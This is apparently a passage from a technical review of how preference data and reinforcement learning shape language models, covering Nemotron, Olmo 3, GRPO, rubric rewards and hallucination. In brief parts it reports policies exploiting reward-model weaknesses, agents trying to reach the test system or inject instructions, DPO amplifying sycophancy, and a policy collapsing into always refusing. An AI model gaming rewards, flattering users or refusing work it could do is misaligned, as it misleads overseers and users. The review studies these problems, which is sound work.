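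Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. In a repeat of the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior ones, although this result relied on another model, GPT-5, to identify the inferior summaries. Self-preference is real for some judges but usually much smaller than it first appeared. It doesn't apply directly to the budget experiment, because gpt-oss-20b neither wrote nor labelled the training data there.

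Preference leakage is more relevant. It occurs when a judge favours a *student* trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts and fine-tuned separate students on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, using both students' teachers as judges. For each student they calculated

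$$\frac{w_{\text{own}} - \bar{w}}{\bar{w}}$$

where $w_{\text{own}}$ is its win rate according to its own teacher and $\bar{w}$ is the average of the two judges' figures. The leakage score is the mean for the two students. If each teacher gives its own student 62% of the wins and the other teacher gives that student 38%, the score is 24%.

| Relationship or training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|
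| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same family and series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but a different series wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only labelled pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

These scores are for Mistral 7B students with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers. With GPT-4o and Llama, leakage was close to zero. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' work, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the leakage between GPT and Gemini. A student seems to pick up stylistic habits that its teacher then rewards, and it picks them up much more readily from the teacher's answers than from its labels.

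In the budget experiment, the synthetic data came from models in the Llama and Qwen families, and the judge was an OpenAI model, so any leakage should be fairly small. But Lambert notes that developers of open models commonly train them on the outputs of closed commercial ones, so these models may have inherited some of OpenAI's style.

The prompt for labelling the synthetic summaries and the prompt for grading the finished models share several criteria, including an instruction to give less weight to polished sentences. Synthetic training therefore taught the models some of the criteria that the judge later applied. The grading prompt also tells the judge to penalise summaries that are longer than the post. Synthetic-trained models wrote shorter summaries than human-trained ones, so this penalty may have helped them.

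To check the judge, two of the authors graded 50 comparisons per task themselves:

| Agreement between | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| The two authors | 80% | 60% |
| First author and judge | 72% | 78% |
| Second author and judge | 76% | 66% |

The judge agreed with the authors about as often as the authors agreed with each other. But with only 50 comparisons, each figure is uncertain by 11 to 14 percentage points either way. The authors' 60% agreement on summaries is also a weak standard.

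More importantly, the disagreements may favor one training source. The judge and the authors disagreed on 28% of the summaries on average. If the judge was too generous to synthetic-trained models in about three-quarters of the disagreements over their summaries and too harsh in the rest, that alone would raise those models' win rate by about 14 points, enough to explain Llama's 13-point advantage from synthetic data. The researchers would have to break down the disagreements by training source to rule this out.

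They also compared the judge with a newer Qwen model, which agreed with it on 84% of helpfulness comparisons and 66% of summaries. A second judge can reveal one model's quirks but not a bias that both share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), for example, judge models' ratings of how wordy answers were had a correlation of 0.87 with the answers' actual length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

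The objection is weaker for helpfulness. HelpSteer3's answers resemble an assistant's, and in two of three cases the same judge preferred the models trained on it to the best models trained on synthetic data. The objection is strongest for SHP and TL;DR, where people wrote all or some of the training answers.

### Small models, small budgets

The ceiling for synthetic data is specific to this 8-billion-parameter generator. A stronger model might raise it, though probably at a higher price per pair. The researchers also trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original network and trains a small set of added parameters. This made the many runs affordable, but full fine-tuning might make better use of a large human dataset.

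They didn't test safety, which can fall while other scores rise, as it did after training on Chatbot Arena votes. They also didn't check separately whether the helpful answers were true.

The human budgets were also small by commercial standards. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one, with data delivered over six weeks and part of the early batches discarded. That would buy about 385,000 examples at $1.30 each, although specialist annotators surely cost more. The largest human dataset in the experiment had 12,000 examples, so the results are a better guide for a university group with a few hundred dollars than for a leading laboratory.

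## Nemotron and Olmo 3: two open training recipes

Two larger developers, Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), chose different sources of preference data. Nvidia, a chip company, pays people to compare answers and uses their judgments to train its Nemotron models. Ai2 builds the preference pairs for its Olmo 3 models almost entirely from other models' answers and judgments. Unlike the leading commercial laboratories, both publish much of their data and describe their training stages.

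### 40,000 comparisons by specialists

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's main human dataset, which contains 40,476 comparisons. The instructions came from real conversations with chatbots. Two different models from a pool of 17 answered each instruction, and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions compared the answers. The data company Scale AI managed the annotators for the first three subsets below, and the translation company Translated managed the rest.

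| Subset | Comparisons | Extra requirement for annotators |
|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | None |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | 4,918 | A degree in a relevant subject |
| Code (14 programming languages) | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering |
| Multilingual (13 languages) | 8,063 | Fluency in the language |

Three to five people judged each pair independently. They chose one of six options, ranging from the first response being much better to the second being much better, and justified the choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use language models. The programmers had instructions to value helpful comments and good style as well as correctness.

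For each pair, Nvidia kept the three judgments that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those were more than two steps apart. The finished dataset had a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This measure penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. The figure isn't comparable with the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers, because Nvidia had already removed the outliers. Removing them reduces noise and probably discards some honest minority opinions, but it doesn't correct a bias that most annotators share.

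The dataset seems to contain such a bias. Wang and colleagues trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on different subsets and tested them on RM-Bench, where one answer is right and the other contains an error. When both answers were short, the model trained on the three English subsets picked the right one 84.6% of the time and the multilingual model 84.7%. When the wrong answer was longer, the figures were 59.8% and 78.3%. The English model had learned a much stronger bias toward length. The subsets differ in vendor, language and source of instructions, so it's hard to say which was responsible.

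The multilingual reward model scored higher overall on RM-Bench than the English one (82.4% against 79.9%) but produced a worse policy. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct scored 62.4 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark judged by a model. Reinforcement learning raised this to 87.0 with the English reward model but only 69.8 with the multilingual one. The English model's bias toward long answers may even have helped, since judge models often share it.

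Some evidence suggests that the human labels were worth buying. On JudgeBench, another test of telling correct answers from incorrect ones, the English reward model scored 73.7%. The same starting model scored 64.9% when trained on one dataset that combines human and model labels, and 66.9% when trained on another. But those datasets also contain different instructions and answers, so the gap may not come from the labels alone.

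### A reward model that reasons first

A generative reward model, unlike an ordinary one, writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring them. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, this raised the best JudgeBench result from 73.7% to 75.1%, or to 78.6% when the model judged each case 32 times. They thought generative models were impractical for RLHF because each judgment takes more than 100 times as much computation as with an ordinary one.

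Seven months later Nvidia was using one for RLHF anyway. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how the company trained Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on HelpSteer3, part of a dataset of Chatbot Arena votes and some synthetic safety examples. For each pair the model predicts a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each answer and a ranking from 1 to 6. Its reward is

$$R = -10\, I_{\text{format}} - |p_1 - h_1| - |p_2 - h_2| - |p_r - h_r|$$

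where each $p$ is a prediction, each $h$ is the corresponding label in the dataset, and $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the labels are 4, 2 and a ranking of 2, and the model predicts 4, 3 and 3. The reward is −2. Nobody labels the reasoning itself. Training simply favours whatever reasoning tends to end in the right scores.

### GRPO: a group instead of a value function

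Nvidia trained both this reward model and the Nemotron policies with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each instruction, the current policy writes a group of $G$ answers, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage, which then goes into PPO's clipped objective:

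$$\max_\theta\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, as in PPO. The table shows an example with a group of four answers, whose rewards have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.21.

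| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.41 |
| B | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.47 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.94 |
| D | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.94 |

Training makes the tokens of A much more likely, those of B slightly more likely, and those of C and D less likely. If all four answers had earned 0.6, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the instruction. So it makes sense that Nvidia removes tasks its SFT model already solves every time.

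Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences. Rewards of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 also give the best answer an advantage of +1.41, although the gap may be only noise in the judge's scores. The training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) subtract the group's mean but skip the division, which seems sensible for this reason. They also drop the KL penalty.

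GRPO replaced PPO in many recipes mainly because it needs no value function, which takes up memory and is hard to train well when the model gets only one score after thousands of tokens of reasoning. GRPO instead samples several answers to each prompt and averages their scores. This is practical for mathematics and code, where a program can score each extra answer with little compute.

The method also has drawbacks. Nemotron 3 Nano generates 16 answers to each instruction, while InstructGPT generated one. Every token in an answer shares one advantage, so a correct step in a failed solution is penalized as much as the mistake. Dropping the value function is popular, but evidence that it improves the finished model is limited. Wang and colleagues used a similar method, RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others, because it had performed substantially better than PPO and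 DPO in earlier Nvidia experiments.

### Nemotron's stages

Three further reports describe the later models: *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). In the table, "verifiable RL" means reinforcement learning on tasks where results are checked by a program, against a reference answer, or sometimes by a judge model.

| Model | Demonstrations | Stages after SFT | Human preference data |
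|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Nano, December 2025 | 18 million | Verifiable RL, RLHF, verifiable RL | HelpSteer3 and Arena votes |
| 3 Super, April 2026 | Over 7 million | Verifiable RL, software engineering, RLHF | The same, plus newer data |
| 3 Ultra, June 2026 | No comparable total | Verifiable RL, then two rounds of specialist teachers and distillation | A larger training set, size not given |
| 3.5 Super, October 2026 | No comparable total | Verifiable RL with RLHF, specialist teachers, distillation | Similar to Ultra's, plus newly collected data |

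Models wrote most of the demonstrations. For 3.5 Super, Kimi K3 answered the mathematics and science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote proofs and GLM-5.2 solved programming problems. All three are Chinese open-weight models. Human preferences are a tiny part of the total by count, with about one HelpSteer3 comparison for every 450 of Nano's demonstrations. However, each comparison helps train a reward model that then scores many answers.

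For each instruction, Nvidia arranges Nano's 16 answers in a ring and compares each with the next, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each answer is shown once first and once second, so position bias tends to cancel out. Answers grew longer during training, mostly in the written reasoning, which the reward model is not given. A bonus for answers shorter than others in the same group cut the length by 30% without lowering accuracy.

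For Ultra, Nvidia built a bigger reward model on top of Ultra. Its researchers had noticed that larger and more capable policies exploited weaknesses in the reward model more often, especially when the reward model was smaller. Gao and colleagues had found no effect of policy size on this in 2022. Nvidia gives no measurements, and its policies are far larger than the ones Gao and colleagues tested, so both findings could be right.

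In Nemotron 3.5 Super, human preferences mostly reach the final model through a teacher. Nvidia trains an "alignment teacher" with RLHF, scoring its answers against fixed ones from Google's Gemma 4 31B. The final model then learns from this teacher and other specialists through on-policy distillation. The alignment teacher handles 20% of the prompts in the first round of distillation and 30% in the second. The smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning is trained with only SFT and verifiable RL.

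After the new chat training, 3.5 Super won 52.7% of comparisons on Nvidia's internal chat benchmark, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, while the much larger Ultra won 34.3%. The two models nearly tied in human votes on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) after correction for style, with 3.5 Super at 1420 and Ultra at 1426, a difference well within the margin of error. Without the correction Ultra led by 32 points, and with an adjustment for factuality 3.5 Super led by 55. The newer model's scores are preliminary and rest on 2,328 votes. Nvidia used an internal chat benchmark to guide the alignment teacher's training, so some of the gain on its benchmark may reflect Gemini's preferences.

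These reports show that Nvidia keeps buying human preference data. None of them describes a run in which model-made labels replaced the human ones, so we can't tell from them what the models would lose without human preferences.

### Checklists as rewards

The alignment teacher's reward is an average of scores on separate criteria. Ultra's reward model also judged separate principles when it was given several, but Nvidia used only its overall verdict for training. The newer approach is a step towards rubric rewards, in which a person or a model writes a checklist for one particular prompt and a judge model marks each item. If item $j$ has weight $w_j$ and mark $s_j$, the reward is

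$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose the prompt asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The checklist might require the letter to describe the fault, say when it began, ask for a repair by a certain date, stay polite and be under 150 words. If the five items are weighted equally, a letter that meets four of them earns 0.8. OpenAI's rule-based rewards used one small set of statements for all its safety prompts, whereas this method allows a separate checklist for each prompt. Nemotron 3 Super was trained this way on complicated instructions.

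A checklist makes the judge's job easier, because "Does the letter give a date?" depends less on taste than "Which letter is better?" But anything missing from the list doesn't affect the score, so a letter that cites a made-up law to frighten the landlord could still score 1.

The reward for the expert-built tasks is meant to close some of these gaps for agents that use software tools. The basic reward is the share $c$ of required criteria met, less a deduction for forbidden content. If the agent breaks a rule about what it may change, or causes a side effect nobody asked for, the reward becomes $0.25c - 0.25$. An agent that does everything required but also deletes an unrelated file therefore gets zero. Trying to reach the system behind the test environment, or to inject instructions, gives a reward of −0.25. These penalties cover only the kinds of cheating the designers thought of.

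### Olmo 3 and the gap between two models

Ai2's recipe comes from Tülu 3, its 2024 project to turn Llama 3.1 into an assistant. Tülu 3 used SFT on about a million demonstrations, then DPO, then RL with verifiable rewards. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applied the recipe to Ai2's own pretrained models, and Olmo 3 keeps the same order of stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) explains that Ai2 trained the same Olmo 3 base model in three ways: "Think" for explicit reasoning, "Instruct" for conversation, and "RL-Zero" with RL but no SFT.

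*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the preference pairs in a DPO stage of the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Pairs | Source of the label |
|---|---|
| 125,000 | A rule that prefers the stronger model's answer |
| 125,000 | GPT-4.1, choosing among answers from 23 open models |
| 10,000 | Synthetic pairs for longer conversations |

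The first group needs no judge because a stronger and a weaker model answer the same instruction, and the stronger model's answer counts as better. This rule is sometimes wrong, but it is right often enough to be useful and costs almost nothing. Ai2 calls the approach delta learning, after the gap in quality between the answers.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that, after SFT, training the Think model further to imitate answers from Qwen3 32B made it worse. The same answers improved the model when Ai2 paired them with worse ones and trained on the pairs with DPO.

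Pan and colleagues' formula, in which DPO favours answers that are more common among the chosen than the rejected, suggests why. Suppose the policy checks its arithmetic in 40% of its answers, the stronger model does so in 30% and the weaker one in 10%. Imitating the stronger model would pull the policy down towards 30%. But checking is more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, so DPO reinforces it. At $\beta = 1$ the formula multiplies the policy's odds of checking by about 3.9, the ratio of the two models' odds, and the rate rises to 72%, far above that of either model. Whatever the two models have in common cancels out, including many of their shared faults.

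This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues' experiments, in which improving the chosen answers helped a lot, while widening their gap in quality from the rejected answers hardly helped. The models' different starting points may explain this. Pan and colleagues' model still had much to learn from the best answers, while Olmo 3 Think had apparently learned what it could by imitation and could only learn more from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers.

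The same arithmetic amplifies unwanted differences. If the stronger model also agrees with users more readily, DPO can teach the policy to agree more than either model does. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced a lower rate than training on the cheaper stronger-and-weaker pairs alone. This is one of the few experiments on either model family that isolates a source of preference data.

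Two comparisons come close to testing Ai2's preference data against Nvidia's, with opposite results. Djuhera and colleagues found that Tülu 3's preference pairs, the TuluDPO dataset, beat the original HelpSteer. But the original HelpSteer is much smaller and older than HelpSteer3, and over a third of its instructions were rated average or worse by a model. In the fixed-budget experiment, HelpSteer3 did better than synthetic data for two of three models, but one small model wrote all the synthetic answers. Nobody has yet published a test of the current human and synthetic datasets under the same conditions.

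### What the leading companies buy

Lambert says that leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that the balance of human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. As first author of the Tülu 3 paper, he knows the field well, but he can't inspect the data of the companies he describes.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, directly or through vendors, despite having the strongest models. This suggests that the companies thought people could supply something their models couldn't, but it doesn't show that they wanted preference labels. Lambert notes that developers also pay people to write instructions and to work on problems at the limit of what models can do.

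Little is publicly known about the data market. According to Lambert, contracts with data vendors often forbid the buyer to publish what it bought, and some vendors have advertised customers they never worked with. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both all its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Nvidia comes closest and has even released Ultra's reward model, but it doesn't state in its reports how many new preferences it has collected since HelpSteer3 or who supplied them.

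## Do instruction-trained models become less reliable?

Nvidia's and Ai2's published scores measure how often a model is right, but a user also needs to know when it will be wrong. A calculator that fails on one sum in twenty at random can be more dangerous than one that fails on every sum above a million, because nobody can tell which results to check. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) examined whether the errors of 32 models were predictable in this way. They found that instruction-trained models gave more correct answers than models that had only been pretrained, but also more wrong ones.

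### More than 9,000 questions, each asked 15 ways

Ten of the models belonged to OpenAI's GPT family, ten to Meta's LLaMA family, and twelve to BLOOM, an open project by the BigScience collaboration. Some were "raw", meaning only pretrained, and the rest had also had some form of instruction training. The questions covered five tasks: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering multiple-choice science questions, and transforming information, such as shortening the talks in a conference timetable. The researchers phrased each question in 15 natural ways and used simple rules to sort about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

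Avoidant answers include refusals, excuses, admissions of ignorance, and text that isn't an answer, such as an unrelated continuation from a raw model.

Difficulty concordance is the degree to which a model's errors fall on questions that people find hard. Paid participants judged the difficulty of sample questions, and the researchers used these judgments to build a scale from 0 to 100, where a question's score is the percentage of people expected to get it wrong. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18 and "ngiotuq" scores 50. A perfectly concordant model would answer every question correctly up to some score and miss every question above it. In a later collection of examples by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-preview fell far short of this. It found "electroluminescence" in a jumble of 19 letters but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy".

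Avoidance is most useful when a model can't succeed. If it can't add two 100-digit numbers, declining does the user little harm, while a wrong total looks just like a right one.

Prompt stability is the chance that a result survives a change of wording. For example, a model might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" but solve "3913 + 92 =". The researchers calculate

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(P(\text{correct}' \mid \text{correct}) + P(\text{not correct}' \mid \text{not correct})\Big)$$

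where the prime marks a second, randomly drawn phrasing of the same question. Suppose a model gets one question right in 12 of its 15 phrasings and another in only 3. Its accuracy is 50% and its stability is 0.68. A model that always gets the first question right and the second wrong has the same accuracy but a stability of 1, and its users can learn which question not to ask.

### Fewer non-answers, more wrong ones

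The instruction-trained models were correct more often than the raw ones and more consistent when questions were reworded. They also avoided far fewer questions, but a rise in wrong answers matched much of that drop. In the GPT family, avoidance fell from the smallest GPT-3 to text-davinci-003, rose slightly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and nearly disappeared with GPT-4. Avoidance also fell in the LLaMA models, but by less. It rose little, if at all, as questions became harder.

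Whether instruction training makes a model less reliable depends on how reliability is measured. Suppose a raw model gives 20 correct, 60 avoidant and 20 incorrect answers to 100 questions, and its instruction-trained version gives 50, 10 and 40. Zhou and colleagues focus on the share of failures that are wrong answers rather than avoidant ones, which in this example rises from 25% to 80%. The trained model's non-avoidant answers are right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for the raw model, but it also gives twice as many wrong answers.

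Much of the raw models' avoidance was text that couldn't be read as an answer, which wasn't necessarily a sign of caution. Instruction training therefore did not clearly remove an ability to recognise hard questions. Explicit admissions of ignorance even became more common among the trained models' avoidant answers, though not consistently. Still, users are less likely to rely on an irrelevant reply than on a plausible error.

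The researchers found no level of difficulty at which a user could safely stop checking the answers. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions in any task, after correcting for lucky guesses in science. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard questions. It came closest to being safe to leave unchecked in science, where its answers were almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

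People checking the outputs didn't make up for this. In a second study, participants marked answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They marked wrong answers as correct too often for safe use, except on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to verify. They could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject more answers to them. Futurism reports that participants misjudged 10–40% of answers. Most were not experts, so a specialist checking work in their own field might do better. The study also doesn't separate the effect of persuasive wording from the difficulty of checking the answers.

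### Which part of the training was responsible?

The instruction-trained models had little in common beyond the name. Only two groups have raw partners with the same pretraining data and configuration.

| Models | Training after pretraining | Matched raw models |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 and 002 | SFT on human demonstrations and selected model samples | No |
| text-davinci-003 | PPO, with a reward model trained on human comparisons | No |
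| GPT-3.5 Turbo | RLHF by an undisclosed method, with safety training and output moderation | No |
| GPT-4, two versions | As above, with rule-based rewards | No |
| Llama 2 Chat, three sizes | RLHF with PPO and fine-tuning on the best of several samples, plus safety training | Yes |
| BLOOMz, six sizes | Fine-tuning on many tasks, with no human preferences | Yes |

It's impossible to tell from the GPT models which method caused the change, because the models from the smallest GPT-3 to GPT-4 differ in release date, training method and probably data and size, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough to separate the effects. The nine LLaMA and BLOOM pairs allow a cleaner comparison, although the researchers ran the largest BLOOMz in a compressed form.

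Across those pairs, the trained versions avoided answering much less often and made many more errors. The results therefore still support the claim that some kind of instruction training replaces non-answers with wrong answers. BLOOMz showed this pattern without human preferences or PPO, so neither can be the general cause. Imitation alone may be enough, because it can teach a model to state facts it doesn't know, a risk that Gudibande and colleagues raised about copying ChatGPT.

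Preference training could still add to the effect or reduce it. We can't tell which from Llama 2 Chat, because Meta applied SFT, preference training and safety training together. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers have usually penalised hedging, but OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, so this can't be true of every dataset.

Some of the change also comes from scale. Among raw models, the share of incorrect answers rose considerably with the amount of computing used in pretraining. Instruction training also can't explain the lack of a safe region, since the raw models had none either. The study didn't vary whether people or models supplied the data, so its results can't show whether synthetic demonstrations or labels would have done better.

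### SFT, PPO and DPO measured separately

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured the effect of each training stage separately. They fine-tuned four pretrained models (Pythia 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B, and Llama 7B) on the chosen answers from about 100,000 of Anthropic's human-labelled HH pairs. For each model, they then ran PPO and DPO independently, both starting from the same SFT model.

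| Measure | Effect of SFT | Effect of PPO or DPO | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness: correct choices on TruthfulQA | Most of the fall | Smaller | 25% lower |
| Bias: agreement with stereotypes | Most of the rise | Smaller | From under 40% to over 80% |
| Ethics: wrong actions judged acceptable | Fall | Further fall | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) |
| Privacy: revealing details marked as private | Smaller | Most of the rise | 12% more leakage |
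| Toxicity | Slight rise | Slight fall | No clear change |

The changes in truthfulness and privacy are measured relative to the starting level and averaged over the models and both methods. Truthfulness and bias worsened mostly during SFT, which fits the evidence from BLOOMz. Privacy worsened more during preference training. In the privacy test, the user gave the model a phone number or similar detail, said it was private and then asked for it. Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness pairs had taught the models to comply with the latest request.

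The bias and ethics results may both reflect a greater readiness to answer "Yes". To measure bias, the researchers presented 1,152 stereotyped statements and counted how often the model said "Yes" when asked whether it agreed. To measure ethics, they described 983 actions, all of them wrong, asked whether each was morally wrong, and counted "No" as a failure. Li and colleagues attribute the rise in bias to a habit of agreeing with users, but the same habit would also improve the ethics score. Including some innocent actions, for which the right answer is "No", would have exposed this habit.

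The loss of truthfulness may be consistent with the gain that Ivison and colleagues got from DPO on HH data. Their 13-billion-parameter model had already learned to answer questions from other demonstrations, and they never trained it to imitate HH's answers alone. Li and colleagues' models learned to answer by imitating HH's answers, some of which may have been false, and this imitation training caused most of the loss.

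The tests also differed, since Li and colleagues asked models to pick one of four or five options, while Ivison and colleagues used classifiers to grade written answers. Small models often do little better than chance on multiple-choice questions, and a fall from 24% to 18% correct would be a 25% relative loss. The result is therefore a warning about training small models to imitate this dataset, but it doesn't show that preference training makes models less truthful in general.

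### Why a model guesses

Zhou and colleagues cite earlier evidence that RLHF damages calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and its success rate. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues' models also became more predictable in their word choices. Llama 7B's perplexity on its own text, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it was choosing between, fell from 6.4 to 6.1 after SFT, and to 5.7 after PPO or 5.9 after DPO.

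A well-calibrated model can still give false answers. If a pretrained model has no information about someone's birthday, a calibrated prediction spreads its probability over 365 dates, so any date it gives will almost certainly be wrong. In an idealised setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should give a false date for at least about 20% of all birthdays. Some of the wrong answers in Zhou and colleagues' study may therefore come from pretraining, with instruction training turning them into fluent replies.

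Training a model to say "I don't know" moves it away from the distribution it learned in pretraining. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) therefore describes post-training as reducing false statements while making the model less calibrated. This can help users, provided the model declines the questions it would have got wrong.

Most tests give developers no reason to aim for this. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess earns $p$ on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always at least as good. With a penalty $L$ for each error, answering pays only if

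$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero, a one-point penalty for wrong answers makes answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and a three-point penalty raises that threshold to 75%. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

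OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows how much this hides. The first four columns give two models' results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and the last column applies a penalty of 1.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

o4-mini had slightly higher overall accuracy, but gpt-5-thinking-mini made about a third as many errors. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

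A model might guess more selectively if the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. All four abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but with penalties of 3 and 9 each still scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question.

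The researchers also tried a simple remedy: the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This reduced errors in every model but also lowered accuracy, so it seemed to make the models worse under ordinary grading. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved the score at every penalty. With no penalty, the model used its second attempt to choose the better answer instead of abstaining.

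The experiment shows that the usual grading can give the less reliable of two systems a higher score. It doesn't show how much this grading has led models to guess, because the researchers didn't train matching models under different scoring rules.

### Paying a model to stop

Training experiments provide more direct evidence, although they use questions with checkable answers instead of human preferences. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward damages calibration. Its remedy has the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and uses the reward

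$$R = z - (z - q)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while the same answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01. The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. Training this way improved calibration as well as accuracy.

A simpler idea is to give partial credit for admitting failure. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate reward $c$ for a safe fallback, such as "I don't know". Training with GRPO and RLOO often failed under this scheme. In a maze where the goal was worth 1 and an easy-to-reach safe square was worth 0.4, both methods soon produced a policy that always went to the safe square. Nearly every attempt then received the same reward, which left these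 group-based methods almost nothing to learn from.

The researchers therefore maximised a different quantity:

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\,\log(1-p_E)$$

Here $p_S$ is the probability of success and $p_E$ the probability of an error. Suppose a policy succeeds 1% of the time and falls back 98% of the time, with $c = 0.4$. Doubling its success rate by turning fallbacks into successes raises the average reward by only 0.006, but raises this objective by 0.42. The logarithm gives successes much more weight when they are rare, so the policy can recover from falling back too often.

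Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way on mathematics, with instructions in the prompt that set how cautious it should be. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, errors fell from 79.1% at the boldest setting to 8.9% at the most cautious, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model declined to answer most of the problems it would have got wrong. The drop in errors was so large partly because the prompt for the boldest setting told the model always to attempt an answer. The effect carried over to unanswerable questions in subjects such as history and medicine, where greater caution also led to better-chosen abstentions.

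Training a model to be cautious doesn't always lower its success rate. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, a reward of 0.5 for avoiding mines without finishing the board raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suspect that safer play led to positions that were easier to win. Their results show that reinforcement learning can teach a model when to stop as well as how to succeed, though they haven't tested the method on large models or coding agents.

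### Do newer models still show the pattern?

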